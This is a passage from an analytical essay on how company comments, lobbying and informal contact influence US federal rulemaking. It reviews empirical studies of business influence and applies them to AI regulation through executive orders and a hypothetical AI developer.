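Defenders of close contact reply that these methods are often slow and expensive. Two of the three examples concern effects on health, which Coglianese and colleagues agree outsiders can study. It is harder for outsiders to find out how a plant could cut its emissions or what that would cost. An agency can compel a company to provide information only where Congress has given it the power, and the FDA had no general subpoena power when it was investigating tobacco. A company can also contest a demand through several stages of review. Officials must know what to ask for, and a company under pressure tends to answer only the exact question. A cooperative company will explain the background and answer follow-up questions, which matters most when officials don't yet understand the problem.

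Some evidence contradicts the claim about speed. *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of how companies suppressed data on that chemical, quotes Paul Gilman, science adviser to the head of the EPA in 2002. Gilman said that working with outside parties on toxicity assessments was taking staff at least as much time as doing the reviews in-house, and had not saved time or money as the agency intended. Officials have to check what an interested party gives them, and checking can take as much time as doing the work themselves.

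Pesticide law also weakens the claim that companies share information only when officials treat them as partners. Companies can't sell a pesticide without submitting data on it. The American law on industrial chemicals has no such requirement, and Meyer and colleagues report that most chemicals in commercial use lack enough data for anyone to assess their hazards. The two laws cover different risks, since pesticides are meant to harm living things and people spread them on food crops. Even so, the requirement gives companies a strong reason to produce data, whereas a company that may sell its product until the government proves harm gains by keeping quiet.

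This approach still leaves companies in charge of much of the testing. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* acknowledges a growing literature in which industry-funded studies favour their sponsors more often than other studies do, but argues that government-funded scientists may feel pressure to find harm, and that researchers' views may determine who funds them rather than the reverse. Whatever the cause, a regulator would want the underlying data and someone independent to check it, which is part of the case for government AI testing institutes.

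A stronger argument is that companies disclose more in private. An AI developer may show an official test results that it would never put in a public file for competitors to read, and other companies are likely to punish one that exposes a common industry practice. Coglianese and colleagues therefore accept less transparency in exchange for better information. But competitors are often best able to spot misleading claims about costs or technology, and they can't correct claims made in private.

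## The case that formal participation changes little

The capture argument and the argument from expertise both assume that companies can still change officials' minds. Sceptics doubt that they can during the formal stages of rulemaking. They argue that an agency makes the important choices before it publishes a proposal, and that afterwards it pays more attention to the president and Congress than to commenters. If they are right, the rule would usually be the same whether a company ignored the comment period or spent months on its submission.

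### What the comment period is for

The best-known version of this argument comes from Elliott, a former chief lawyer at the EPA. His *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* (1992) compares notice and comment to Kabuki, a highly formal kind of Japanese theatre. Just as Kabuki actors display passions that people feel elsewhere, the comment period is a formal display of something that "in real life takes place in other venues". Elliott thought that no administrator who genuinely wanted outside views would rely on it to get them.

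Elliott thought outsiders influence rules, but outside the comment process. Agencies still put a lot of work into comments, largely because judges made them. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that the 1946 Act requires only a notice, a chance to comment and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts added the duty to answer important comments in the 1970s and 1980s. In one of the leading cases, from 1977, the Food and Drug Administration had required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism, but it never answered a comment warning that so much heat would ruin some kinds. The court refused to enforce the rule against a company that smoked whitefish.

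Since then, an agency that expects a lawsuit has had to read every comment, find the important ones, and either change the rule or explain why not. Explaining is often easier than making a change big enough to require a new proposal, which is one reason some rules have long preambles even though their text barely changed. But the fish case also gives agencies a reason to fix the text when a comment exposes a mistake, since a court can strike down a rule over a bad explanation.

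### How agencies protect the rules they want

A comment is less likely to change a rule if the agency already knows what it wants. Rachel Potter, a political scientist who used to review agencies' rules at OIRA, argues that officials have their own policy preferences and are good at getting their way. She calculated in *Writing the Rules of the Game* (2014) that nearly three quarters of the more than 4,000 rules agencies proposed between 2000 and 2010 became law. She also cites a study of 878 rules, 60% of which agencies had started without an order from Congress.

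Some of these rules went against what Congress wanted. In the 1960s, for example, the Federal Trade Commission required health warnings on cigarette packets and in cigarette advertisements. Congress temporarily took away the commission's power over the advertisements, but the requirement for packets survived.

Much of Potter's later work is about how agencies time their rules. An agency can hurry a rule through while the political climate is friendly and slow it down when the climate is hostile, hoping it will improve. Potter tested this in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, using more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with the agency, and the complexity of the rules did not account for the delay.

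Agencies have other ways to protect a rule, and Bell's review of Potter's book *Bending the Rules* gives several examples. An agency can open the comment period while Congress is in recess, or wait for a more sympathetic head of OIRA. It can also choose how to present the subject, as the FDA did in the 1990s when it described its tobacco rule as protecting children rather than adult smokers. The agency therefore decides how long a company has to comment, when the comment period falls and how easy the proposal is to understand.

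Bell is not convinced by all of Potter's evidence. Potter found that agencies write longer preambles when they expect opposition, and suggested that this may discourage busy congressional staff and judges from reading closely. But an agency that expects a lawsuit also needs to explain itself more fully. The easiest way to hide what a rule does would be to write a confusing summary, and Potter found only a modest effect of that kind. Bell finds Potter's evidence on the other tactics more convincing, though Potter accepts that strategic and innocent delay are hard to tell apart.

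The same research raises doubts about how closely agencies follow politicians. After Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010, the head of the EPA, Lisa Jackson, had to testify there twelve times in a year. The agency still issued more than 150 significant rules during that Congress, about as many as in earlier ones. But the president was friendly to the agency, and the number of rules doesn't show how strict they were.

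Politicians rarely have time to follow rules themselves. In the Niskanen Center's 2019 podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Potter explained that interest groups read the Federal Register closely and alert Congress, the courts and the White House to rules they dislike. A comment that officials ignore may therefore still provide the basis for the kind of congressional challenge that Hall and Miler describe.

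Some people would be glad if comments had little effect. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) distinguishes two standards for judging agencies, one based on what voters want and the other on what their elected representatives want. Neither gives special weight to the people who submit comments.

### Rules without a comment period

Agencies sometimes issue rules without proposing them first. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers the 1,177 major rules, those with the largest economic effects, that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 128, or about one in nine, had no earlier proposal. Most of the 128 were interim final rules, which take effect first and are open to comment later.

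| Major rules, January 2013 to January 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All major rules | 1,177 |
| Issued without an earlier proposal | 128 |
| Of these, interim final rules | 116 |
| Interim final rules for which the agency claimed "good cause" | 82 |
| Interim final rules that invited comments afterwards | 115 |
| Interim final rules that no final rule followed | 64 |

The pandemic accounts for much of this. Agencies issued 55 of the 128 rules in response to Covid-19, and 30 of those dealt with a single programme of loans to small businesses. Without the 55, agencies skipped the proposal for about six major rules a year. The figures show that agencies can avoid comment when they are in a hurry, which is also when companies may most want to be heard, but not that agencies routinely avoid it on their most important rules.

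Later comments had mixed results. People commented on 109 of the interim rules, and one rule drew more than 120,000 comments. Agencies later issued final versions of 52, and for 49 of these they recorded how they had considered the comments. The Department of Education, for example, changed its rule on cancelling the student loans of disabled borrowers. But 64 rules had no final version in which commenters could look for a reply.

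GAO's figures end on the day Donald Trump began his second term, so they exclude the wider use of the good-cause exception since then. GAO says it's too early to know how much this will change the long-term pattern.

### Executive orders and AI

Sceptics can make a stronger case about AI, because the American government has made much of its AI policy without a comment period. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*, described the order as a sharp change of policy. A president can do this without publishing a draft or answering comments, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies and courts do not treat the president as one.

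Elections can matter just as much. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the comments that agencies had collected while carrying it out did not prevent this. Commenters also have little influence over trade policy. A rule on which countries may buy advanced AI chips can affect a company more than any reporting requirement, and the government can often issue such a rule without first publishing a proposal because it concerns foreign affairs.

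None of this shows that AI companies had little influence on the June order. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order's framework for frontier models as voluntary, so officials had good reason to ask only for what developers would accept. They may have chosen 30 days because they thought it was long enough to test a model, or because they expected companies to refuse anything longer.

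By the autumn, companies were openly involved. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This fits Elliott's argument, since the companies could take part without a comment period, but it doesn't support the broader claim that what companies want makes little difference.

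### When an agency softens a rule in advance

Political scientists use the term "anticipated reaction" for cases where people change what they do because they expect a particular response. An unchanged proposal therefore doesn't prove that companies had no influence, because its drafters may have already adjusted it to the response they expected from companies.

Suppose the agency in the earlier example wants AI developers to report serious accidents within 12 hours. Its lawyers expect Halden to sue, so the agency proposes 72 hours instead. Halden sends a short letter of support, which makes no difference, and the agency keeps the 72-hour deadline in the final rule. Someone who compares the proposal with the final rule will find no change, although the agency had already given Halden another 60 hours because it expected a lawsuit.

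Some agencies go further and negotiate the first proposal with the groups most likely to sue, according to *Participation in the U.S. Administrative Process*. GAO's figures include a more open version of this. Of the 128 rules without an earlier proposal, 12 were direct final rules, which take effect unless someone raises a serious objection. Eleven of the 12 were energy efficiency standards, for which the law allows direct final rules when manufacturers, states and efficiency advocates jointly recommend a standard. No objection led an agency to withdraw any of the 12. Comments changed none of these rules, but manufacturers had already given input on the efficiency standards.

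Other evidence suggests that contact outside the comment period affects rules. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) studied 125 rules that three federal agencies issued between the early 1980s and 2009. They found that officials took seriously the groups that followed a rule, and they reject the idea that participation is mere window-dressing. But in line with Elliott's account, they also found that much of the participation that mattered came before or after the comment period.

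Anticipated reaction is easy to overuse, however. If researchers treat a changed rule as evidence of company influence and an unchanged rule as evidence of earlier influence, no result could count against the theory. Potter's work also suggests that an agency expecting opposition may keep a rule as strict as before and either delay it or publish it when Congress is away.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens before the proposal and when companies become more or less able to fight a rule.

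| What a researcher could compare | If the agency followed its own preferences | If the agency softened the rule in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the final rule | Little change | Little change |
| An early staff draft and the proposal | Any changes have nothing to do with who might object | The proposal is weaker where a strong opponent is likely |
| Proposals before and after it becomes harder for companies to sue | Equally strict | Stricter afterwards |

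Comparing proposals over time would be the most useful. A draft can become weaker for other reasons, such as new data or advice from the agency's own economists, so a weaker proposal doesn't by itself show that officials feared a lawsuit. If proposals became stricter soon after a court made lawsuits harder to win, and nothing else had changed, fear of lawsuits would be the most likely explanation for why the earlier proposals were weaker.

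In practice, something else has usually changed. In June 2024, the Supreme Court made rules easier to challenge by deciding in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If agencies feared lawsuits, that should have led them to write softer proposals. But a president committed to deregulation took office seven months later, so it is hard to tell which event caused any softer proposals since then.

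Early drafts would help, but they are hard to get. Agencies have to identify the substantive changes they make to a significant rule after sending it to OIRA, but not the ones they made before.

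## Do public comments change final rules, and whose comments?

Most political scientists who study the question now accept that comments sometimes change final rules. They still disagree about how often, and about whether agencies grant companies more of what they ask for than anyone else. Since the late 1990s, they have compared proposed rules, comments and final rules to test whether changes that commenters asked for are as rare as Elliott's comparison of the comment period to theatre implies.

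### Small studies and a bias towards business

The first studies covered few rules and mostly found that comments had little effect. In 1998, Marissa Martino Golden studied 11 rules from three agencies and found that comments were unlikely to lead to significant changes, and that it made no difference who had sent them. Agencies were more willing to change a rule when commenters agreed about what was wrong with it. In the same year, Steven Balla studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. He found that the agency in charge made few changes in response to comments. In 2004, William West found significant changes in only 16 of 42 rules and could not tell whether comments had caused them. Shapiro (2013) reviews all three studies in *When Will They Listen?*.

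A study of eleven rules is too small to rule out an advantage for companies. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) used a larger sample of more than 30 Labor and Transportation department rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared whether commenters wanted more or less regulation with the direction in which the final rule moved. Business comments helped predict the change, but other comments did not. Business also had more influence on rules where it supplied a larger share of the comments.

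Few people outside the affected industry would have followed these rules, so companies may have less influence when newspapers and members of Congress are watching. Results also vary between agencies. According to Shapiro's review, a 2002 study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, found little evidence that companies had more influence than other commenters. But in the 90 EPA air pollution rules that Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied, changes were four times as likely to favour business as any other party.

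### When equal treatment still favours business

A fourfold difference could mean that the agency grants a larger share of business requests. It could also mean that business makes more requests.

Suppose an agency proposes a rule on AI accidents, and commenters ask for 100 changes. Companies and their trade associations ask for 60 of them, and consumer groups and universities ask for 40. Staff judge each request on its merits, without looking at who sent it, and happen to grant 40% of the requests from each side.

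| | Business | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 | 40 |
| Granted | 24 | 16 |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the 40 changes | 60% | 40% |

Comparing success rates would show no bias, but the final rule would include 24 changes that companies wanted and 16 that other groups wanted. If the two sides wanted opposite things and every change mattered equally, the final rule would be eight changes closer to the companies' position than the proposal was. If the other groups could make only ten requests, they would win four at the same success rate, and companies would account for 24 of the 28 changes, even though the agency had become no friendlier to industry.

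Equal treatment could therefore explain why Yackee and Yackee found that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. It does not explain their other main result, because an agency that treated all comments equally should also have made some of the changes that commenters outside business asked for.

The example counts all changes equally, but changes to real rules vary in importance. One exemption for small developers could matter more than 20 corrections to definitions. The studies below mostly count changes too, so they have the same weakness.

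### Which requests agencies grant

Shapiro looked at individual requests instead of whole rules. He chose 12 rules with very large economic effects, on subjects such as sulphur dioxide, construction cranes and cigarette warnings. The rules drew an average of 1,126 comments each. Agencies group comments by issue when they reply in the preamble, so his two research assistants recorded what the commenters wanted on each issue and how the agency responded. They found 708 issues, and commenters criticized the proposal on 660 of them. The table covers those of the 660 for which the assistants could classify the agency's reply.

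| What commenters wanted | Issues | Agency agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A clarification | 149 | 54% |
| A less strict rule | 202 | 41% |
| A stricter rule | 268 | 35% |

Agencies agreed with the commenters on 42% of the issues. In 9% of those cases they changed nothing, either because they thought the proposal already covered the point or because the law did not allow the change. The text therefore changed on about 38% of the issues, much more than the sceptics' argument would suggest. Agencies were most willing to clear up confusion, but they also agreed to 38% of the requests for substantive changes.

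The gap between requests for looser and stricter rules was not statistically significant, so the study provides no firm evidence that agencies prefer to weaken rules. Whether one commenter or several had raised an issue also made no difference to an agency's decision.

Agencies agreed least often with comments that questioned their legal authority, accepting 6 of 42 (14%), compared with 29% of those that raised economic concerns. Shapiro had expected the opposite, since legal objections are the comments most likely to lead to a lawsuit. He suggests that they usually attacked all or most of a rule, so an agency that agreed would have withdrawn the proposal and never written the final preamble that he used as his source. His figures may therefore miss the most successful legal objections.

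His method also relied on agencies' own descriptions of the comments they received, and an agency can merge several awkward objections into one issue and answer them together. He left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because the comments would have taken too long to read. The preambles only occasionally named the commenters, so he could not compare companies with other groups.

### What wealth buys

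The Dodd-Frank reforms required regulators to rewrite much of American financial regulation, which gave researchers a large set of rules with rich and poor commenters on both sides. For *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on 239 rulemakings by seven agencies. They matched 52,672 of them to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, including banks, listed companies and non-profits.

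The clearest results are about who comments. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of ordinary non-profits. Non-profits that commented averaged about $98 million in assets, while those that didn't averaged about $9 million. Among banks of the same size, commercial banks were more likely to comment than savings associations, which exist mainly to provide mortgages.

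Carpenter and colleagues measured success by looking for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal. An organisation's score was the number of words in those phrases. Suppose Halden, the AI developer from earlier examples, writes that "developers must report an accident within 72 hours of confirming that it occurred". If the final rule repeats this sentence, which was not in the proposal, Halden scores 13. Phrases this long seldom match by chance, and excluding the proposal's text removes cases where a commenter quoted it.

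Companies with a higher market value tended to score higher, although the pattern was less clear among non-profits. Comments with more financial terms and legal citations also scored higher. Each extra citation was associated with about 14 more reused words, and about ten extra technical terms with one more. Some of this could reflect length, because longer comments tend to contain more terms and citations and give the agency more phrases to repeat.

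The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between wealth and success was explained by the quality of the comments. Among listed companies, technical language explained a large share of the link and legal citations a smaller one. Campaign donations and lobbying spending explained no significant share. This suggests that money helps at this stage mostly by paying for lawyers and analysts. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a causal reading would require stronger assumptions than they think are justified. One such assumption is that no other factor, such as having former regulators on staff, makes wealthy companies both write better comments and succeed more often.

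They checked their highest-scoring comments by hand and found that the agency had usually engaged with the request. The top score went to a law firm writing for the US Chamber of Commerce and several companies. It sent the SEC a marked-up version of its proposed rule on whistleblowers, and the agency adopted several of the edits. Another high score went to Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group with no industry backing. It asked the agency to extend trading restrictions from banks to their top employees, and the SEC did so. Checking only the high scores shows that the measure catches real successes, but not how many it misses.

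A serious limitation is that this measure counts the preamble as part of the final rule. An agency may repeat a company's sentence in the preamble only to reject it, and Halden would still score 13. If the agency instead gave Halden its 72 hours in different words, Halden would score nothing. Carpenter and colleagues describe their finding as one about text in preambles. It suggests that officials pay more attention to wealthy organisations' concerns, but it is weaker evidence that the binding rule moved in those organisations' favour.

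Steven Rashin, one of the researchers on this project, had reached a different conclusion in 2020. According to Carpenter and colleagues, he examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes. Perhaps most organisations that comment to the SEC can already afford a competent lawyer, so extra wealth makes less difference.

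Other evidence supports the idea that good information persuades agencies, or at least that commenters believe it does. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments on 30 financial rules. About 80% contained only information, such as data, predictions or statements of what the group wanted. Few threatened to go to court or to Congress, and richer organisations made such threats no more often than poorer ones. This is evidence against the idea that comments work mainly as warnings of a lawsuit, though a company with a large legal department may not need to mention that it can sue.

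### Agencies cite many comments they do not follow

A company named in a rule's preamble did not necessarily influence the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) compares the comments that agencies cited in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 with the changes they made to the binding text. About two-thirds of the citations came with no change, according to a summary by Tran and colleagues. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

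A 2019 study by Pamela Ban and Hye Young You found that the SEC was more likely to name an organisation in a preamble if the organisation had spent more on lobbying. If most citations come with no change to the rule, being named shows that an organisation got the agency's attention, and perhaps little more. The third of citations that do come with a change still represents many comments, though Love's comparison cannot show that those comments caused the changes.

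Comments may also affect the research an agency relies on. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) examines whether the EPA changed the research cited in its official estimate of a major air pollution rule's costs and benefits between the proposal and the final rule. It compares the wording of the comments with the cited research. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on the changes. The study covers only one rule, and it measures changes in the rule's justification, which could change while the requirements stayed the same.

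Two recent projects used language models to make much finer comparisons than human readers could manage. *DOCKET* (2026) sampled 1,000 pairs, each a comment and a provision on the same subject, and had a model judge what happened between the proposal and the final rule.

| What the agency did | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Adopted specific wording from the comment | 13.8% |
| Dealt with the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
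| Changed the provision with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Rejected what the comment asked for | 35.4% |

The agency responded in some way to about 30% of the comments. The sample included only provisions that were new or had changed, so the figure for all provisions would be lower.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split 29 EPA proposals into 12,243 separate requirements, such as deadlines, limits and reporting duties, and matched them to comments from a collection of about 70,000. Only 684 requirements had a matching comment. The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that five or more people had commented on, and 51.5% of the rest. But when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Perhaps controversial rules both attract more comments and change more overall.

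By Fan and Yao's figures, roughly nine in ten of the revised requirements matched no comment. They suggest that most revisions have other causes, including White House review, lawsuits and agency staff changing their minds. This is the strongest recent support for the sceptics, but it probably overstates their case. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, a format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao could include only 1,634 of these. A single comment on a definition could also lead the agency to reword dozens of requirements that the comment never mentioned.

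They found little sign that agencies simply follow the balance of opinion. The EPA revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some requirements were in both groups because they drew both support and opposition.

### Letters by the thousand

Members of the public mostly comment through campaigns, in which an advocacy group asks its supporters to send a prepared letter. For *Public Pressure*, political scientist Devin Judge-Lord collected millions of comments on draft rules and found that 100 organisations, mostly public interest groups, had generated more than 80% of them. If the number of letters mattered, public interest groups would have the advantage here.

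Available evidence suggests comment letters rarely change rules by themselves. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Lost in the Flood?*, examined more than 1,000 campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The agency was more likely to cite detailed comments from organisations than form letters. Changes to the rules, such as a later start date or fewer regulated facilities, also matched requests in the detailed comments more often. Balla and colleagues say their data can't definitively show that the campaigns directly influenced the rules, because the data show only whether the outcome matched a campaign's request.

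Judge-Lord objects to comparing long technical comments with letter campaigns, because a group such as the Sierra Club uses both to try to win the same changes. *Policy Influence*, a later chapter of the same research, therefore compares whole coalitions. Judge-Lord coded by hand whether each coalition in a random sample of rules got what it wanted, and found little evidence that more public pressure directly made a coalition more successful. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them. Public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, which encouraged legislators to get involved, but legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

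Groups also choose campaigns partly by how likely they think they are to win, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the letters. Poorer groups may do badly even when their requests are serious. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord examined 182 rulemakings and found that community groups living near pollution and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get what they asked for.

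Campaigns occasionally work. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* covers a 2022 decision on when Medicare would pay for treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The agency had proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 of their relatives and carers objected, making up over a tenth of all comments, and the agency removed the exclusion. Their request to remove one provision was easier to grant than a general demand for a stronger or weaker policy. The quality of their objection may have mattered as much as the number of people who made it.

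### Why influence is hard to prove

Nobody can observe the rule an agency would have written without a given comment, so researchers look for indirect evidence of its influence, such as citations, reused phrases and changes that match a request. The table applies these measures to four invented outcomes of Halden's comment.

| What happened | Named in the preamble | Ten-word phrase reused | Matching change in the rule | Influence |
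|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preamble quotes Halden's sentence and rejects the request | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Because of Halden's comment, the agency makes the change in its own words and credits Halden | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agency had already decided on the change, makes it in its own words and credits Halden | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Halden's objection stops a stricter rule, and the preamble does not mention it | No | No | No | Yes |

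None of the measures always identifies influence correctly. An agency that acted on Halden's comment would leave the same record as one that had already decided.

Several groups often ask for the same change, which Costa and colleagues consider a main difficulty for the field. If a carmaker, a state government and a senator all request a later deadline and the agency grants it, each can claim credit. Researchers who studied only company comments would attribute the change to companies.

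An agency may also propose more than it wants. Shapiro suggests that officials might do this to appear responsive when objections arrive. In *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (2013), Potter describes a related tactic, in which an agency first proposes a rule that takes account of what Congress and the president prefer, then uses comments from interest groups as a reason to move the rule closer to its own preference. In both cases commenters see the text move towards them, but the agency had planned the change.

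This could reverse the earlier example, in which companies won 24 changes and other groups won 16. Suppose agency staff had included 14 provisions they always meant to drop, and companies objected to all of them. Only ten of the companies' changes would then count as influence. If the other groups' 16 changes were all genuine, those groups would have had more influence, even though the published documents showed the companies ahead.

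Success rates are also hard to compare because organisations choose when to comment and what to ask for. A small credit union might comment only when a rule threatens its survival, and ask for something the agency can't easily give. A large bank with a regulatory department might comment on every rule, and include many minor corrections that any agency would accept. The bank would have a higher success rate even if the agency treated identical requests the same way. Fan and Yao think this kind of selection explains much of what they found, because organisations and individuals tended to comment on different rules.

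Some researchers look for evidence outside the documents. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied companies' share prices in the hours after a rule came out, and others have studied changes during White House review.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. West looked at whole rules, and a rule can look much the same after 200 small corrections. Shapiro counted individual issues and so recorded many successes that West's method would have missed. Fan and Yao included thousands of requirements that nobody had discussed, which made comments look unimportant. All three could be right about the same agency, since it may respond to more than a third of the issues people raise but make most of its revisions for other reasons.

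The choice of rules also affects the findings. Yackee and Yackee studied low-profile rules, where companies are often the only people paying attention. Shapiro studied some of the most expensive rules of their period, which Congress and advocacy groups were watching. Financial regulators differ from the EPA in their relationships with industry, and each agency can also behave differently under a new president. In Shapiro's data, agencies agreed with 61% of the issues raised on the three rules they finished under George W. Bush, compared with 34% on the nine they finished under Barack Obama. Shapiro warns against reading much into this difference because there were so few rules, but it shows how easily a small sample could mislead.

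Agencies change rules after comments often enough that the process is hard to dismiss as a mere formality, though they are most willing to clarify wording. Comments with technical or legal detail have more influence than form letters, and wealthy organisations write more of these detailed comments. Companies also comment much more often than other organisations. These findings support the argument that participation tilts American rules toward industry, and that argument doesn't require officials to be biased.

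It is much less certain that officials favour companies over other groups with equally good comments on the same question. Yackee and Yackee's results suggest they do, while Golden's and Rashin's do not. Carpenter and colleagues found that the quality of comments accounts for much of the advantage that wealth brings. A consumer group with better lawyers might therefore close part of the gap, as Occupy the SEC did on one rule. However, none of these studies tested this by giving poorer groups more help and checking whether they won more changes.

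These studies also cannot reliably estimate how much a rule would differ if companies stopped commenting. The 42% in Shapiro's study and the one-third in Love's measure agreement between comments and agencies, only some of which reflects influence. Researchers cannot yet apply these methods to much of AI policy, because many official requests for comment on AI have not led to a binding rule.

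## Is influence exerted outside the comment period?

Companies' contact with officials outside the comment period is harder to study than their comments because the law rarely requires agencies to record it, so much of the evidence comes from agencies that kept records anyway.

### Contact before the proposal

The EPA kept such records while writing the 90 air pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied. Each rule limited toxic emissions from one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students counted the contacts in the EPA's files and sorted them by who made them.

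| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments per rule on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The gap was much wider before the proposal than after it. Some of this contact was unavoidable because Congress had told the EPA to base its limits on the cleanest plants in each industry. Staff had to ask companies what their equipment could achieve, and those formal requests led to another 86 written exchanges per rule.

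Companies did more than answer questions. In interviews Cary Coglianese conducted for another study of EPA rules, one company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, before the agency had really started. The official said it had "a tremendous impact", but may not be the best judge after working on it for so long.

The public side was more involved than the table suggests. State regulators averaged nine early contacts per rule, and those that took a clear position mostly asked for more protection. Environmental groups concentrated on timing. The EPA wrote 73% of the rules under court orders from lawsuits over missed deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought nearly all of these suits. Such suits are cheap and usually succeed, but by hurrying the agency they may have made it even more dependent on companies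 for data.

Of the significant changes made after the comments came in, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests for a weaker rule and more than half of those for a stronger one. These success rates are rough because the preambles seldom named commenters, so the researchers assumed that every request for a weaker rule came from industry, and because the students often disagreed about how to classify requests for a stronger one. The counts of early contacts measure only participation, so its influence on the proposals, if any, remains a guess.

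Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) came closer to measuring influence. It covers 19 transportation rules that began with an advance notice asking for views. Yackee's team interviewed 133 people by phone who had commented on these notices, and nearly 40% said they had also talked to officials off the record. Yackee then checked whether the agency had moved in the direction each person wanted, either in the proposal or by dropping the rule. She estimated that commenters had an 82% chance of getting their way if they had talked to officials off the record, and a 58% chance if they had not.

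State and federal officials made up a larger share of the people who reported private access (39%) than companies and trade associations did (31%). Business participants also rated their private contacts as less influential than other participants rated theirs. But early contacts may be more balanced than usual when an agency publishes an advance notice, because it is already inviting outsiders to contribute. People may also be more likely to call an official they know is sympathetic, so calls could be associated with success without causing it.

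Early contact was far less balanced on the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank reforms that restricts banks from trading for their own profit and investing in hedge funds. Five financial agencies had agreed to publish logs of their meetings. According to *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013), banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the agencies' contacts on the rule before the proposal. The public also took an interest. The council studying how to carry out the rule received around 8,000 letters, but 91% were copies of one form letter, and few of the others discussed the technical definitions that the banks were contesting.

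Krawiec also found more agreement among financial firms than press reports had suggested. This weakens the argument that rival companies limit each other's influence, at least on rules that threaten the profits of most of them. She left open whether the meetings changed the rule. When the final rule came out, The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* counted at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with supporters of reform, and still concluded that the reformers had made a real difference.

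### Getting rules started or stopped

A company may care less about the wording of a rule than about whether the agency writes one at all. An industry can try to set the agenda by formally petitioning an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. In 2017, a group of electric utilities asked the EPA to revisit its rule on storing coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. The agency agreed within four months and loosened the rule the following year, a change it expected to save the industry about $30 million a year. The new administration was loosening many other environmental rules, so it might have done the same without a petition.

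Walters opens *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (2019) with this case but found little sign that it was typical. He tracked every petition to three agencies outside environmental policy from 2000 to early 2016. Businesses petitioned more than others by some measures, but agencies treated different kinds of petitioners fairly evenly. They preferred modest technical updates to existing rules and largely ignored ambitious requests, especially ones that might have burdened a petitioner's competitors. Companies probably gained the most from the updates, because many softened rules they had to follow. Walters does not regard this as capture. But his results cover only a formal, documented channel, and a company that can phone the head of an agency has little need to petition.

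Businesses may find it easier to stop a rule than to start one. *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, a summary in The Regulatory Review, describes a study by Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese of 69 federal agencies between 2008 and 2014. When business lobbying of an agency rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the agency issued about 25% fewer proposals. Agencies were also nearly certain to withdraw a proposal if the businesses opposing it had recently spent heavily on lobbying the agency. Acs and Coglianese argue that lobbying intimidates regulators because it shows that a company can afford a fight in Congress or the courts.

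This is some of the best available evidence for anticipated reaction. Yackee's results also support it. Private contact appeared to help commenters more on the seven rules in her study that agencies withdrew than on the rules that agencies finished, although she had only 41 responses. Neither study rules out that companies lobby hardest when they can see that an agency is already wavering.

### Measuring the value of a meeting with share prices

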